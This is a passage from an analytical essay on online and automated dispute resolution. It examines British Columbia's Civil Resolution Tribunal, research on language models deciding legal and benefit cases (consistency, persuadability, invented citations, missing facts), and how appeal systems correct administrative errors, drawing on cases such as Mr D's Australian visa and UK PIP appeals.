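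Withdrawals are just as hard to interpret. In one month of 2026, the Civil Resolution Tribunal reported that claimants withdrew 232 small claims, while only 22 ended by recorded agreement. The tribunal says many people withdraw because they have settled, but others may have tired of waiting or learned that the respondent had no money. The 45% therefore can't be read as a settlement rate or a measure of satisfaction.

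Default decisions in small claims fell from 39% of closed disputes in 2018–19 to 22% in 2024–25. More respondents may be taking part, or more claimants may be withdrawing before a decision. In 2024–25 the tribunal granted 73 of 83 requests to cancel a default or similar decision, generally because the respondent had never received the notice. Those 73 cancellations are equal to about 7% of the number of such decisions it made that year, but they leave out anyone who did not yet know about the decision or did not know they could ask to cancel it.

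England has a comparable online service, Online Civil Money Claims. Default judgments make up most county court judgments in England, compared with about half of the British Columbia tribunal's decisions. The English figures cover all county court claims, including those companies file in bulk, so the difference does not show that the Canadian procedure is better at getting people to respond.

*Civil justice statistics quarterly October to December 2025* reports that the English courts issued 32,000 enforcement warrants in that quarter, half as many as a year earlier. The fall could mean that more debtors were paying, or that creditors were giving up or waiting longer for a warrant. British Columbia's tribunal leaves enforcement to the courts, and its annual report does not include the number of successful claimants who were paid. Neither set of figures shows how many decisions were right.

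### Satisfaction and delay

Most people who reply to the tribunal's surveys are satisfied with everything except the wait. In 2024–25, 80% said the tribunal had treated them fairly, but only 51% thought it had handled their dispute in a timely way, down from 67% two years earlier. Only 487 of about 11,000 people replied, or 4%. Of those who replied, 71% were applicants and 20% were respondents. The monthly samples are tiny, with 28 replies in August 2026, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026).

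The survey's timing is also a problem. The tribunal invites people whose cases will be decided by a member to take the survey while staff are still preparing the file, so their answers cannot show whether they thought the decision was fair. The tribunal could learn more by surveying a random sample of both sides after the decision and phoning those who do not reply.

The average time to close a dispute rose from 150 days in 2022–23 to 277 days in 2024–25. The tribunal's chair, Lopez, writes in the 2026 post *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do* that a typical small claim can take about two years if it needs a final decision. About six months of that is spent waiting for a tribunal member after both sides have sent in everything. New claims have risen 66% since 2022, and funding has not kept up.

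The budget shows that software has taken over little of the work. The tribunal spent C$14.6 million in 2024–25, of which C$12.2 million (83%) went to salaries and benefits. It spent an average of C$2,109 per closed dispute, although most were small claims worth no more than C$5,000. Better software might save staff some time, but tribunal members would still have to read the evidence.

### What the courts have checked

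The annual report contains no measure of accuracy for members' decisions or the Solution Explorer's advice. Court challenges are a poor substitute for such a measure. By March 2025, members had made 9,802 final decisions, and people had filed 165 applications for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful.

| Type of claim | Final decisions | Court challenges | Challenges per 100 final decisions |
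|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | 6,911 | 56 | 0.8 |
| Strata | 2,370 | 97 | 4.1 |
| Motor vehicle injury | 181 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Intimate images | 121 | 1 | 0.8 |

The low rate of court challenges for small claims does not mean members decide them more accurately. Few people would pay to go to the province's Supreme Court over C$5,000, and Slaw's *Go West* notes that small claims originally had a separate route to the Provincial Court. The strata figure includes appeals filed under older rules. Some challenges may also concern decisions that were not final.

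When courts review the tribunal's decisions in strata, society and cooperative disputes, they must accept its findings of fact, reading of the law and use of discretion unless these are "patently unreasonable", which the Civil Resolution Tribunal (2021) explains as plainly or obviously wrong. A judge may therefore have to uphold a strata decision they would have made differently. Courts review small claims decisions more strictly. According to Clicklaw's *Small Claims Appeals*, they generally ask whether the decision was correct, though they defer more on facts and discretion.

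The tribunal's decisions sometimes fail even the lenient test. One strata bylaw allowed patio furniture on balconies, and two owners had an inflatable hot tub on theirs. A tribunal member decided that the tub was furniture, following earlier decisions in which the tribunal had considered whether an object was easy to move. A judge upheld the decision, but the Court of Appeal overturned it in 2024. The appeal judges considered the ordinary meaning of the bylaw's words, its purpose, and the risk of water draining from the tub.

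The hot tub raises the same difficulty as Hart's toy car. A program built on the tribunal's earlier decisions would probably have checked whether the tub was easy to move, and so repeated the mistake in every similar case.

In another case, an owner said that the president of the strata council had approved some building work, and the council denied it. The tribunal relied on written evidence and ordered the owner to undo the work. A court sent the case back because the tribunal had not properly considered whether it needed a fuller procedure, such as an oral hearing, to find out what had happened. The parties had no lawyers, so the court thought the tribunal should consider this even if nobody asked.

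Lawyers need the tribunal's permission to take part in many cases. Canadian Lawyer's *B.C. Court of Appeal quashes tribunal decision over decision not to allow* reports that the tribunal refused to let a lawyer represent a strata corporation facing a C$26,000 claim. The Court of Appeal quashed that refusal in 2020. In a passage quoted by BC Injury Law, the judges criticised the tribunal for calling a dispute over a sunroom "typical" without accounting for its complexity. People can therefore misclassify a difficult case as routine, just as a sorting program can.

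The annual report summarises two other cases, about a ceiling repair and some parking spaces, in which the courts upheld the tribunal's decisions. These are selected cases, so they do not give a success rate. To measure accuracy, the tribunal could ask experienced judges to decide a random sample of closed cases without seeing the original results. It should also measure how often two judges disagree, since the law sometimes allows more than one outcome.

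### Motor accidents

The tribunal's growth is evidence about how far an online procedure can extend while people keep making the decisions, but not about whether software could judge the cases. Small claims and strata disputes already required judgement, for example about whether a contractor's work was good enough.

In April 2019 the province gave the tribunal power over injury claims from road accidents, including the sole power to decide whether an injury was legally "minor". It could also decide liability and damages of up to C$50,000. The Trial Lawyers Association of British Columbia challenged the law, arguing that it took powers the constitution reserves for the superior courts. In March 2021 the chief justice of the B.C. Supreme Court ruled against sending these claims to the tribunal, according to The Georgia Straight's *B.C. Supreme Court chief justice strikes down law referring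 minor auto-injury claims*.

A divided Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in May 2022 (Gambrill, 2022). The Supreme Court of Canada closed its file in January 2023, and the tribunal continues to hear these claims. The dispute was over which people should decide the claims, so the outcome gave the tribunal legal authority but did not show that its decisions were accurate.

In *Secret Decisions and AI Submissions*, the lawyer Mulligan argues that the online process works well for disputes over a barbecue or a C$300 bicycle, but that the province has extended it too far. Mulligan objects to tribunal members deciding claims against ICBC, the public car insurer, because the government appoints them on renewable contracts and could decline to renew a member who ruled against it.

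The tribunal describes itself as independent and neutral. Its members serve terms of up to five years, which gives them more security than the yearly renewals that Mulligan describes, but the government still controls reappointment. To look for bias, researchers could check whether members rule for ICBC more often as their terms run out. In at least one case, a court ruled against the tribunal for refusing to hear a driver's claim against ICBC. The judge, quoted by BC Injury Law, found the refusal patently unreasonable because it would have left the driver with nowhere else to bring the claim.

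### Intimate images and the dispute with X

Since January 2024, the tribunal has been able to order people and internet companies to remove intimate images shared without consent. It can also award damages, and in March 2026 the province raised the maximum from C$5,000 to C$75,000. *Sharing Someone's Intimate Images in B.C. Now Costs Up to $75,000* (Lee, 2026) describes a C$50,000 award against a man who said he had sent the images only in private messages. *Man ordered to pay $75,000 after threatening B.C. woman with intimate images* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the tribunal awarded the full C$75,000 against a man who had shared a woman's images and demanded money to remove them.

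The Civil Resolution Tribunal's orders are harder to apply abroad. In March 2025 the tribunal ordered the social media company X to remove and delete an image of a woman identified as TR. X blocked the image in Canada but left it visible elsewhere. In *Re X Corp* (2025), tribunal vice chair Eric Regehr found that this was not enough and imposed the maximum penalty of C$100,000.

X argued that a British Columbia law could not control what people saw in other countries. Regehr treated this as a constitutional argument, which the tribunal has no power to consider, and so had to presume that the law was valid. The online procedure also went wrong when staff sent X a form meant for a different type of case, with mostly irrelevant questions. They later invited X to send evidence and further arguments, but it sent none.

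TR then sought another C$100,000 penalty because the image was still online outside Canada. This time X supplied much more evidence, including an American legal expert's opinion that the image would not be illegal in the United States. Regehr dismissed the application on 2 November 2026. X had still not deleted the image, but he found that it had made "every reasonable effort" to comply by blocking the image in Canada. He had found the opposite a year earlier. *X can’t be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* (Steacy, 2026) reports that Regehr gave weight to comity, the principle that one country's law should respect the sovereignty of others.

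News reports differ on what happened to the first penalty. The Canadian Press (2026), in *B.C. tribunal rules X can't be fined*, says Regehr reversed it. Steacy, in a fuller account, says Regehr refused an additional penalty and that no court ruling on X's challenge to the first one had yet appeared. Steacy's account fits the application TR had made.

The case also shows how unequal the two sides can be in a procedure designed for people without lawyers. TR represented herself, while X spent about US$119,000 on legal fees and asked the tribunal to make her pay them. Regehr refused, partly because such an order could discourage others from bringing claims against large companies.

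After the first ruling, Mulligan doubted that anyone could enforce the penalty in Texas and objected that the tribunal does not normally publish its orders on intimate images. The tribunal says the details could identify the people it is supposed to protect, so it publishes overall figures instead. Those figures show how many orders it makes but not whether its reasoning is sound or consistent. Publishing more decisions with the identifying details removed, as Regehr did in this case, would let outsiders check its reasoning.

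He also worried that someone could use AI to invent both an image and a victim, then claim money through an online form. The penalty against X would have gone to the provincial government, so a false applicant would have gained nothing from it. But damages go to the applicant, and the new limit could make a false claim much more profitable. TR had disclosed using AI to help draft her arguments, which quoted paragraph 150 of a real court case. Regehr found that the case had only 124 paragraphs and that the quotation did not exist.

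## Language models deciding disputed cases

TR used AI to help draft her arguments, and Regehr noticed that it had invented a quotation. Researchers are now testing whether similar software could do Regehr's job, which is to read both sides' submissions and write a decision.

A language model could decide the dispute over the scratched floor without anyone first defining reasonable care, which weakens the codifiability claim. Decisions that are hard to codify can therefore now be automated, though perhaps less accurately than others. Researchers could test whether accuracy falls by giving a model the same dispute to decide once under a rule and once under a standard.

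### From case file to ruling

A user sends the model instructions, the law, the facts and each side's arguments. The model writes the ruling piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of everything before it. Which continuations are likely depends on the text used to train the model. No line of code defines a legal standard such as reasonable care, so a lawyer who disagrees with the ruling cannot look in the code for the condition that produced it.

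A model's written reasons are some evidence of how it reached a decision, but they may not match that decision. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) ran 24,000 trials in which models judged appeals, and noticed that a model occasionally named one side as the winner after reasoning in favour of the other.

The model's choice of words is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is, so the same file can lead to different rulings. Rephrasing the question can also change the ruling. A ruling may also rely on facts that nobody alleged or on law that does not exist.

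### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compares a rule with a standard by repeating an experiment that Klerman and Spamann ran on 61 US federal judges. In the invented case, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car crash while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has already assessed damages for her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

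Klerman and Spamann varied three things:

- **The court.** In Wyoming, a rule says to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota, a standard points to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both people lived at the time.
- **The place.** The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and both people lived in the other state.
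- **Sympathy.** Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic character, for example a paramedic and not a drug dealer.

This gave eight versions. Each judge had 50 minutes to read one of them, along with a previous judge's findings of fact, a memorandum from each side and the full text of the legal sources. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same documents and ran each version 25 times, for a total of 200 runs. The model had to name a state and explain its choice in a paragraph.

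| Court and place of accident | Expected law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule), Nebraska | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule), Kansas | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard), Nebraska | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard), Kansas | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| All | | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

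The judges applied the expected law 77% of the time under the rule and 46% under the standard, though 13 judges are too few to give a reliable figure for the rule. GPT-5 showed no such drop, although the codifiability claim would predict one for software too. Sympathy made no significant difference to the judges or the model.

Posner and Saran also checked whether GPT-5 might have seen the original study in training. When they asked it where the documents came from, it could not identify the source, and several times wrongly attributed them to the law professor Cass Sunstein. The result stayed the same when they told the model it was taking part in an experiment.

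Gemini 3 Pro also applied the expected law every time, while six other models, mostly older, scored between 50% and 92%. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the two people's home state regardless of the court, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Because its answers never varied, rerunning the same Wyoming file would not have exposed the mistake.

### How open the standard was

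GPT-5's equal scores would be strong evidence against the codifiability claim only if the South Dakota test was a standard. Klerman and Spamann thought the state's courts had turned it into something close to a rule in favour of the shared home state. If they were right, GPT-5 in effect applied two rules correctly, rather than a rule and a standard.

Posner and Saran doubt that the test was so fixed. The guidance that South Dakota follows also lists the place of the injury, the place of the conduct that caused it and the centre of the parties' relationship, and it describes a shared home state as only "likely" to have the strongest link. If Posner and Saran are right, a judge could lawfully have chosen the state of the accident, so there was no single correct answer to score GPT-5 against. Whether or not they are right, GPT-5's 100% score does not show that a model can apply an open standard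 accurately.

The two courts' laws also differed in content, not just form. Wyoming's rule pointed to the place of the accident and South Dakota's standard to the parties' home, so anyone who simply thought home mattered more would have done better in South Dakota, as GPT-4.1 did. Researchers would need to add a court with a home-state rule and another with a standard that usually points to the place of the accident to separate the effects of form and content.

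Some judges may have departed from the expected answer because they thought it unjust. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the expected law required it in 46%, and two Wyoming judges cited a public policy exception to avoid it. Posner and Saran suggest that judges may have wanted a badly injured woman to receive full compensation, and they leave open whether a model that never does this is a better or worse judge. The Dutch childcare cases show why this question is hard to answer. The Rotterdam district court softened the repayment rule years before the Raad van State did, whereas a model that always followed the higher court would have kept requiring full repayment.

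But lawful discretion explains only part of the gap. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer, 14 made a plain mistake about the test by considering where the parties lived by the time of the trial instead of where they lived at the time of the accident. Even if the other 12 acted lawfully, only 34 of the 48 judges, or 71%, would have been right under the standard. The judges would probably have done better in a real court, with clerks, colleagues and more time.

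The experiment also left out much of the work of judging, because a previous judge had found the facts. Nobody had to decide whether Rodgers had driven carelessly or how much pain Parker was in. Running one model 200 times is closer to asking one judge the same eight questions many times than to asking 200 judges. The runs show that GPT-5 handled this dispute reliably, but they don't show that it can judge disputes in general.

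*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), an earlier study with a harder case, used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 federal judges had heard an appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes. The experiment varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o tended to follow the precedent and ignore sympathy, as law students had done, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. The file was too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Some newer models that read the full file did respond to sympathy, and one setting of Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant.

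Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o was probably worse at judging than professional judges because it decided cases the way students did. This inference is weak, because students may follow precedent better than judges do but be worse at everything the experiment did not test.

### Unstable answers

In *Silicon Formalism*, repeated runs of GPT-5 always agreed, but older models have often contradicted themselves on harder questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had split, each in five paragraphs with the names changed. They asked three models who should win each case, 20 times per model, with the temperature at zero to minimise randomness. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

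A legal expert who compared pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had simply weighed the same interests differently. Since the original judges had also disagreed, both outcomes may often have been defensible, so these figures are not error rates. But people with identical cases are entitled to the same treatment. If a model picks one side with probability q, the chance that two identical files get opposite results is

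2q(1 − q)

A model that favours the landlord in 14 runs out of 20 has about a 70% chance of doing so in any one run, so two tenants with the same floor and the same evidence would get opposite results 42% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his post after tossing a coin to settle a custody dispute.

An agency could run the model 20 times and take the majority answer. This would make results more consistent but would not correct an error that the model makes every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on contracts, one model gave the same answer to 25 of 30 questions across twelve versions of the request, but four of those 25 answers were wrong.

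Later tests suggest that newer models answer repeated questions more consistently, at least on easier material. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models apply customer-support rules and asked each model the same question three times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement among a model's answers and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.97. The small GPT-5.4 nano had the lowest score, 0.74.

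Models from different companies agreed with one another much less, at 0.71 when the rules were in English and 0.55 when they were in Korean. Making the models write their reasons before the verdict raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.64. When a customer described the situation relevant to an exception only indirectly, between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading of the exception, depending on the model. An agency that chooses a supplier may therefore also be deciding, without knowing it, whether to follow the words of a rule or its purpose, the question that divided Hart and Fuller.

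Purushothama et al. (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that slight differences in the wording of a question changed how models interpreted legal language. The supplier may also update the model, which can change decisions even if the agency changes nothing. *Confidently Wrong* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on rules with three levels of exceptions rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name. Even this improvement would have led an agency using the model to start deciding some cases differently.

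### Better arguments

A judge has to be open to argument, but a better advocate should not win a case that deserves to lose. Suttle and Lillis measured how much the advocate's skill affects the rulings of language models. They took 15 appeals on which judges had split, from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales, and had four models of differing skill write arguments for each side. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judge. Because the advocates were assigned to sides at random, a judge unaffected by the quality of the arguments would have ruled for each advocate about half the time.

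The stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71% of the time, and about 60 to 63% for the large commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, some judges favoured the strongest more than 90% of the time.

Good advocates probably sway human judges too, and the study has no human figure for comparison. A low score is not always a good sign, since a model may seem hard to persuade only because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. But the result matters for tribunals designed for people without lawyers, because a landlord with a better chatbot could gain an advantage over a tenant with an equally good case.

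### Invented and outdated law

A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) lists 2,203 court matters involving AI-invented material, of which 1,264 date from 2026. The list includes judges' own orders, although most attention has gone to lawyers and people representing themselves. The count grows as more people use AI and as more courts check for invented material, so it is not an error rate. Across eight generations of ChatGPT models, the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall.

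A model may also cite a real law but use the wrong version of it. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine model set-ups on cases governed by either the current or an older version of a statute. All nine scored above 70% on the current-law cases and below 25% on the older-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested separately, got 41% of the older-law cases right at its lowest reasoning effort and 33% at its highest. This matters for benefit appeals, which often concern payments made years earlier. The Korean addendum also showed how easily a coder can miss a temporary provision.

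Posner and Saran avoided these problems by giving GPT-5 all the relevant law. Models do much worse when they have to find the law themselves. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), an answer passed only if it met every criterion. On average, models passed 44% of questions on health law, 32% on administrative law and 15% on family law. They passed 20% of questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, and 30% of the others.

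Software that retrieves the right provision may still misread it. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested Westlaw AI, a commercial research tool, on whether states let unemployed people qualify for benefits through an alternative period of past earnings. For Indiana, the tool answered yes and cited a real provision, which only extends the usual period for some injured workers. An adjudicator who checked only that the citation existed would not have caught the error.

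Knowing the law is also not enough to write a good ruling. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. With legal materials to consult, GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but its written ruling, the best of the three, scored only 37 out of 100. These models are well out of date, so the gap between the multiple-choice and written results is more informative than the scores themselves.

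### Missing facts in benefit claims

Adjudicators of unemployment claims often have to apply a standard to an incomplete file. For example, if an employer in Colorado cuts a woman's pay from $35 to $25 an hour and she resigns, her eligibility for benefits depends partly on whether the cut was unreasonable. Under the state's guide, adjudicators should consider, among other things, whether the cut affected only her or everyone in the same job. If the file lacks this information, the adjudicator should obtain it before deciding.

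For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to test whether models would ask for more information when essential facts were missing. They wrote 250 questions and withheld one to four essential facts from 56% of them. All the models received the relevant law and official guidance. When given a plain question, four AI systems were right in 84 to 90% of the complete cases, but on average they asked for more information in only 15% of the incomplete ones.

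| | Complete cases right | Incomplete cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, plain question | 84% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 90% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, plain question | 85% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed instructions | 68% | 90% |
| Checklist method | 89% | 89% |

When asked a plain question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Michigan's system had also made findings against claimants because information was missing. Telling the models to withhold a decision when facts were missing helped, but GPT-5.2 then withheld one in many cases that it should have decided.

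In the checklist method of Afane and colleagues, one part of the system lists what the law requires, a second compares each requirement with the facts, and a third reviews the comparison and can overrule it. The system decides only if no essential fact is missing, and otherwise reports what the adjudicator needs to find out. The method brings back some of the codification that language models seemed to make unnecessary. Nobody has to define an unreasonable pay cut, but the model works better with a list of the facts relevant to whether a cut is unreasonable.

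The method would be harder to use in small claims. When a claimant and an employer contradict each other on a decisive point, the method treats the conflict as a gap that requires more fact-finding. An unemployment office can phone the employer. But when a landlord and tenant disagree about marks by a door and neither has a photograph, there may be no more evidence to find, and the adjudicator still has to decide.

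### Insurance claims and compounding errors

*InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 invented claims for car, property and health insurance. The models decided correctly whether to pay in 74 to 80% of claims, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48 to 73%. Human experts decided correctly whether to pay in 96.8% of a sample. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because they had the individual rules in front of them and the models made this decision without them.

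When the models judged the rules one at a time, GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5% of them correctly but got every rule right in only 36.9% of claims. That is close to the result of the formula for combining many facts, pⁿ, for the average claim, which involved about 23 rules (0.955²³ ≈ 0.35). In 48% of all claims, the model misjudged at least one rule but still made the right decision on payment. Those claimants would get the right result but might be given wrong reasons for it.

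The models were least accurate on what had happened and what had caused the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol was right about this in 73% of claims, compared with 93% on whether the contract and claimant qualified and 92% on coverage and exclusions. The facts were hard to establish even in this highly codified domain, where experts had broken the law down into statements that were either true or false.

The unemployment and insurance tests both used invented files. Real ones are messier, with vague statements and documents that contradict one another. Posner and Saran preferred experiments partly because a model's training data may include published judgments and their outcomes. Researchers could avoid this by using unpublished small claims or benefit appeals decided after the model's training ended. Two adjudicators could decide each file separately, and the researchers could check whether the model's decisions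 differed from the adjudicators' decisions more often than those differed from each other.

### Arbitration and court pilots

Organisations have begun using such tools without waiting for tests of that kind. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, offers an AI arbitrator for cases that can be decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in, and a human arbitrator signs the award. By March 2026 the AI arbitrator had issued no awards, so there were no results to judge its accuracy by.

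The restriction to documents suits a language model because nobody has to assess a witness in person, but the documents may omit facts that matter. The arbitrator's signature protects the parties only if the arbitrator reads the file as well as the draft. Staff at Revenue NSW approved whole batches of orders based on green lights, and an arbitrator could approve a fluent draft just as easily.

A court in Los Angeles has piloted Learned Hand, an AI tool for judges. Here too, the judge remains responsible for the ruling. To find out whether the tool improves rulings, the court could assign it to some cases at random and have other judges assess the rulings without knowing which were made with the tool.

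Benefits agencies are trying more limited tools. According to Afane and colleagues, Colorado has piloted AI to help its adjudicators work more accurately and efficiently, and New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects fuller information when people first file a claim. An assistant like New Hampshire's could ask the woman whose pay fell to $25 an hour whether her colleagues had taken the same cut, so that the adjudicator would have the answer before deciding.

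## Notice, appeal and the power to override

Better questions at the start would prevent some mistakes, but the woman who resigned over a pay cut could still get a wrong decision. To have it corrected, she has to learn of the decision, understand the reasons, see that they are wrong and object before the deadline. Her objection then has to reach someone able and willing to change the result.

### How many errors an appeal system corrects

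Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 2% of them are wrong. Of the people affected, 60% recognise the error, 30% of those object, and 80% of the objections succeed. The number of errors corrected is then

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 288

The agency has made 2,000 mistakes and corrects about 14% of them. It could try to improve any of the three rates.

| Step | Rate now | Errors corrected if the rate rises by 10 points | Errors corrected if the rate reaches 100% |
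|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the error | 60% | 336 | 480 |
| Objecting | 30% | 384 | 960 |
| Succeeding | 80% | 324 | 360 |

Getting people to object matters most here, because more people drop out at that step than at any other. A flawless appeal body would correct only 72 more errors. Agencies can make objecting easier, as Germany does by letting debtors challenge a payment order without giving reasons. They can also make objections harder to win. People who disputed a Robodebt had to prove what they had earned years earlier, so they could lose even if they owed nothing.

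Preventing errors can achieve more than correcting them on appeal. If the agency cut its error rate from 2% to 1.7%, it would avoid 300 mistakes, more than its whole appeal system corrects. An appeal becomes much more valuable if the agency treats it as a sign of a wider fault, because software that gets one case wrong will often get similar cases wrong. The agency can then search for those cases without waiting for each person to object. HMRC did something like this when it used payroll records to restore thousands of Child Benefit payments.

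The same error rate does more harm if the agency stops paying before it reviews the case. Suppose each wrong decision ends a benefit of 100 euros a week and a review takes 11 weeks. If payments continue during the review, the 288 people who win their cases never miss a payment. If payments stop immediately, each goes without 1,100 euros, and a refund in week 11 doesn't help with rent due in week 3. More people would probably notice the error if their money stopped, so the agency might correct more mistakes and still do more harm.

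Scotland offers Short-term Assistance to people who challenge a decision to reduce or stop certain disability benefits. It keeps their income at the old level during the challenge. People have to apply for it, so some who qualify may miss out. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review Decision making for Adult Disability Payment* (2026) covers how many take it up.

### Mr D's visa

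The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a case in which almost every step worked except the last. A foreign citizen, whom the Ombudsman calls Mr D, lived in Australia with his wife and two children. He had applied for a protection visa and held a bridging visa while he waited. The Department of Home Affairs refused the application, and he appealed to a tribunal.

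The tribunal split the family's case between two divisions, although Mr D had asked it to hear everything together. The first division set aside the refusal and sent his application back to the department. Three months later, the second division ruled that it had no jurisdiction over his application, because the first had already dealt with it. The department recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason for it.

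That entry triggered the automatic cancellation of his bridging visa in October 2023. Under the regulations, a bridging visa ends if the holder's appeal did not comply with the law on such appeals. Mr D's appeal had complied, and he had won it.

Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The department told Mr D to apply again, then refused his application, incorrectly saying that he had no valid protection visa application open. It refused his next application because nobody had revoked the cancellation, which was still in place only because the department had not checked the ruling in its own files. When he complained, it replied that it could not review a decision it had already made, and told him to stop complaining about it.

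Mr D's employer had suspended him because he no longer had a visa, and the family had no income for more than two months. The department granted his third application but did not apologise or tell him that he could seek compensation. The Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The department accepted all six recommendations, which included an apology and a review of its safeguards for automated decisions.

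A single case can't show how often this happens, but Mr D needed three applications even with a lawyer and a document that proved him right. Someone with neither would probably have given up sooner.

### Who appeals

Appeal figures for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, are unusually detailed. They mainly concern human decisions, because a health professional assesses the claimant and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides the claim. But people challenging an automated decision would face many of the same obstacles, such as deadlines, forms and long waits.

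Since 2013, claimants have typically had to ask the DWP to reconsider before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), 28% of reconsiderations in the past five years changed the award. Of the people who completed a reconsideration of an initial decision made between 2021 and 2025, 34% went on to appeal. If reconsiderations of initial decisions also changed the award 28% of the time, at least 38% of these people neither had their award changed nor appealed.

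Tribunals overturned only 3% of all initial decisions. This figure differs from the error rate because it leaves out mistakes that the DWP corrected earlier or that nobody took to a tribunal. It may also include decisions that were reasonable on the original evidence, if the claimant later supplied more.

The DWP's own concessions are harder to explain away. In 45% of appeals against its reviews of existing awards, it changed the decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing. All these claimants had already been through a reconsideration, but many got a better result only after appealing. New evidence may explain some of these changes.

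The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (2026) describes reconsideration as a filter that reduces the number of cases reaching tribunals. It could do this by correcting mistakes, but also by wearing claimants out. The median reconsideration took 79 days in January 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years* puts the average wait for an appeal at 33 weeks. A claimant who needs both stages may therefore wait about ten months.

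DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) draws on interviews with 37 claimants, 20 of whom had not asked for a reconsideration. Thirteen of those 20 had received no award. Some people did not challenge the decision because they were satisfied with it. Others were emotionally exhausted or thought the DWP would not change its mind, and some could not remember the decision letter mentioning a way to dispute it. Language problems also affected whether people challenged a decision. Those who found the letter clear had often had help from friends, family or a charity, and one person had learned about reconsiderations from a Facebook group.

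Many of those who did ask were angry or felt that the decision had dismissed their experience, especially if they had scored zero points. Smaller errors may therefore go unchallenged more often, since a payment that is 20 euros too low is less likely to make someone angry than a refusal. The 37 interviews are too few to show how common each reason is.

A low number of challenges is also hard to interpret. Claimants of Adult Disability Payment, which has replaced PIP in Scotland, are less likely than PIP claimants to seek a fresh decision, and the Scottish Commission on Social Security commissioned research into why. The decisions may be better, or people may find it harder to challenge them.

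### Checking every decision

A common remedy is to have a person check the machine's decision before it takes effect, so that nobody has to object. But reviewers also make mistakes. In the example with 2,000 wrong decisions and 98,000 right ones, a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong decisions and spoils 1% of the right ones will fix 1,000 errors and create 980. If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects and d the share of right decisions the reviewer spoils, checking everything improves accuracy only if

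e × c > (1 − e) × d

The more accurate the machine, the harder it is for a reviewer to meet this condition. Reviewing only the cases in which someone objects is much more efficient. Suppose 360 people with wrong decisions object, as in the first example, along with 840 people with right ones. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 1% of the right ones will fix 288 errors and create about eight. This doesn't help the 1,640 people with wrong decisions who never object, so an agency might still check every decision where a mistake would be disastrous. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that people decide cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable groups and only monitor the rest.

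### What reviewers do in practice

Sweden's employment service uses an algorithm to predict which jobseekers will struggle to find work and recommend support programmes for them, but caseworkers may depart from its recommendations. The booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, so *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) could estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm.

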